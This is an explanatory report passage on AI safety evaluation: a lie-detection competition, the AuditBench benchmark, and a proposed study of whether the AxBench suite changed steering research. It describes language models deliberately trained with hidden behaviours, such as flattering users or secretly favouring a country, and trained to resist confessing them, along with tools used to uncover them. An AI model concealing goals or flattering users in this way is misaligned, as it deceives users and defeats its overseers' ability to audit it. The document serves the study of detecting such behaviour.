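Simply asking a judge scored 0.96 on Iris, so a score of 0.97 is less impressive than it would look without that baseline. EleutherAI concluded that Iris was too easy. Its improvement on Notus is much more informative because the baselines there did little better than guessing.

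In EleutherAI's black-box method, the judge answers the user's question itself, then breaks the suspect reply into separate claims and decides whether it is deceptive. This works best when a lie is a false claim that the judge can check from its own knowledge. It is less useful when a more capable model's lie falls outside that knowledge, or when the model misleads by leaving things out.

The leaderboard influenced EleutherAI's choice of methods. In the first week, another team's black-box entry had a higher balanced accuracy than every white-box entry, which strongly encouraged EleutherAI to concentrate on black-box methods. That entry was later disqualified because it used a stronger judge than the rules allowed. The change still worked well for EleutherAI, which led both leaderboards for most of the month. Despite the prizes, only 19 of the 30 teams that signed up submitted anything.

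### Baselines for auditing tools

One of the DeepMind authors had told Marks that he was particularly excited about tasks such as auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned auditing into a benchmark. Its co-authors include Marks and Arthur Conmy, another author of the DeepMind post.

AuditBench has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and was trained further to make the model less likely to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions the model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. In the baseline, the agent can only chat with the model. Each other configuration adds one tool. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

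| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer the agent has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. Tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing.

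Comparison with the default agent is useful because it shows that several tools add nothing and one does harm. But the default agent may be too weak a baseline to show why the three best tools succeed. All three include a helper model, and none of the 13 configurations gives a helper model to an agent that uses only ordinary chat. Tool outputs also don't count towards the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens, so the lead of more than 20 points could come partly from trying many more prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also well behind current models, and a newer agent might find more with chat alone.

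Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced accurate clues when tested alone but didn't help the agent, which sometimes hardly used the tool or couldn't separate the clues from noise. A low score on AuditBench may therefore reflect the agent's limitations as well as the tool's.

### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether AxBench changed research on steering language models, one could compare papers from before and after its release in January 2025, then make the same comparison in a similar field without a suite, perhaps the steering of image generators. The second comparison is needed to show how much would have changed anyway, because language models also got better at following instructions over this period, and that alone might have led more authors to test prompting.

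Suppose the share of papers that include prompting rises from 30% to 55% in steering, and from 25% to 40% in the comparison field. The estimated effect of the suite is

(55 − 30) − (40 − 25) = 10 percentage points

This estimate is valid only if the two fields would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the fields were moving in parallel for several years before 2025, though parallel trends wouldn't rule out every difference. People may have built AxBench because steering researchers were already becoming worried about baselines.

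An effect of this size would be hard to detect. With n papers in each of the four groups, the standard error is

√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.60) / n] ≈ 0.94 / √n

A study would need about 700 papers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, because the standard error would have to be about 10 / 2.8 ≈ 3.6 points. Detecting a 25-point effect would take only about 110 papers per group.

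The people coding the papers shouldn't know when each one appeared. They would record whether it includes prompting, how much tuning each method received, whether the new method wins, and whether the paper uses AxBench or only cites it. They should analyse papers by AxBench's own authors separately. Preprints revised after January 2025 would be especially useful. If prompting appears only in the later version, and a published review had asked for it and named AxBench, the suite's influence is fairly clear.

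Published papers can't show how many weak methods their authors abandoned. Some conferences make rejected submissions public, so one could check whether they became less likely after 2025 to accept methods that lose to prompting. Only a survey of researchers could give some idea of how many methods were never submitted. One could measure whether effort moved by following the groups that published on steering in 2024 and comparing their later topics with those of groups in the other field.
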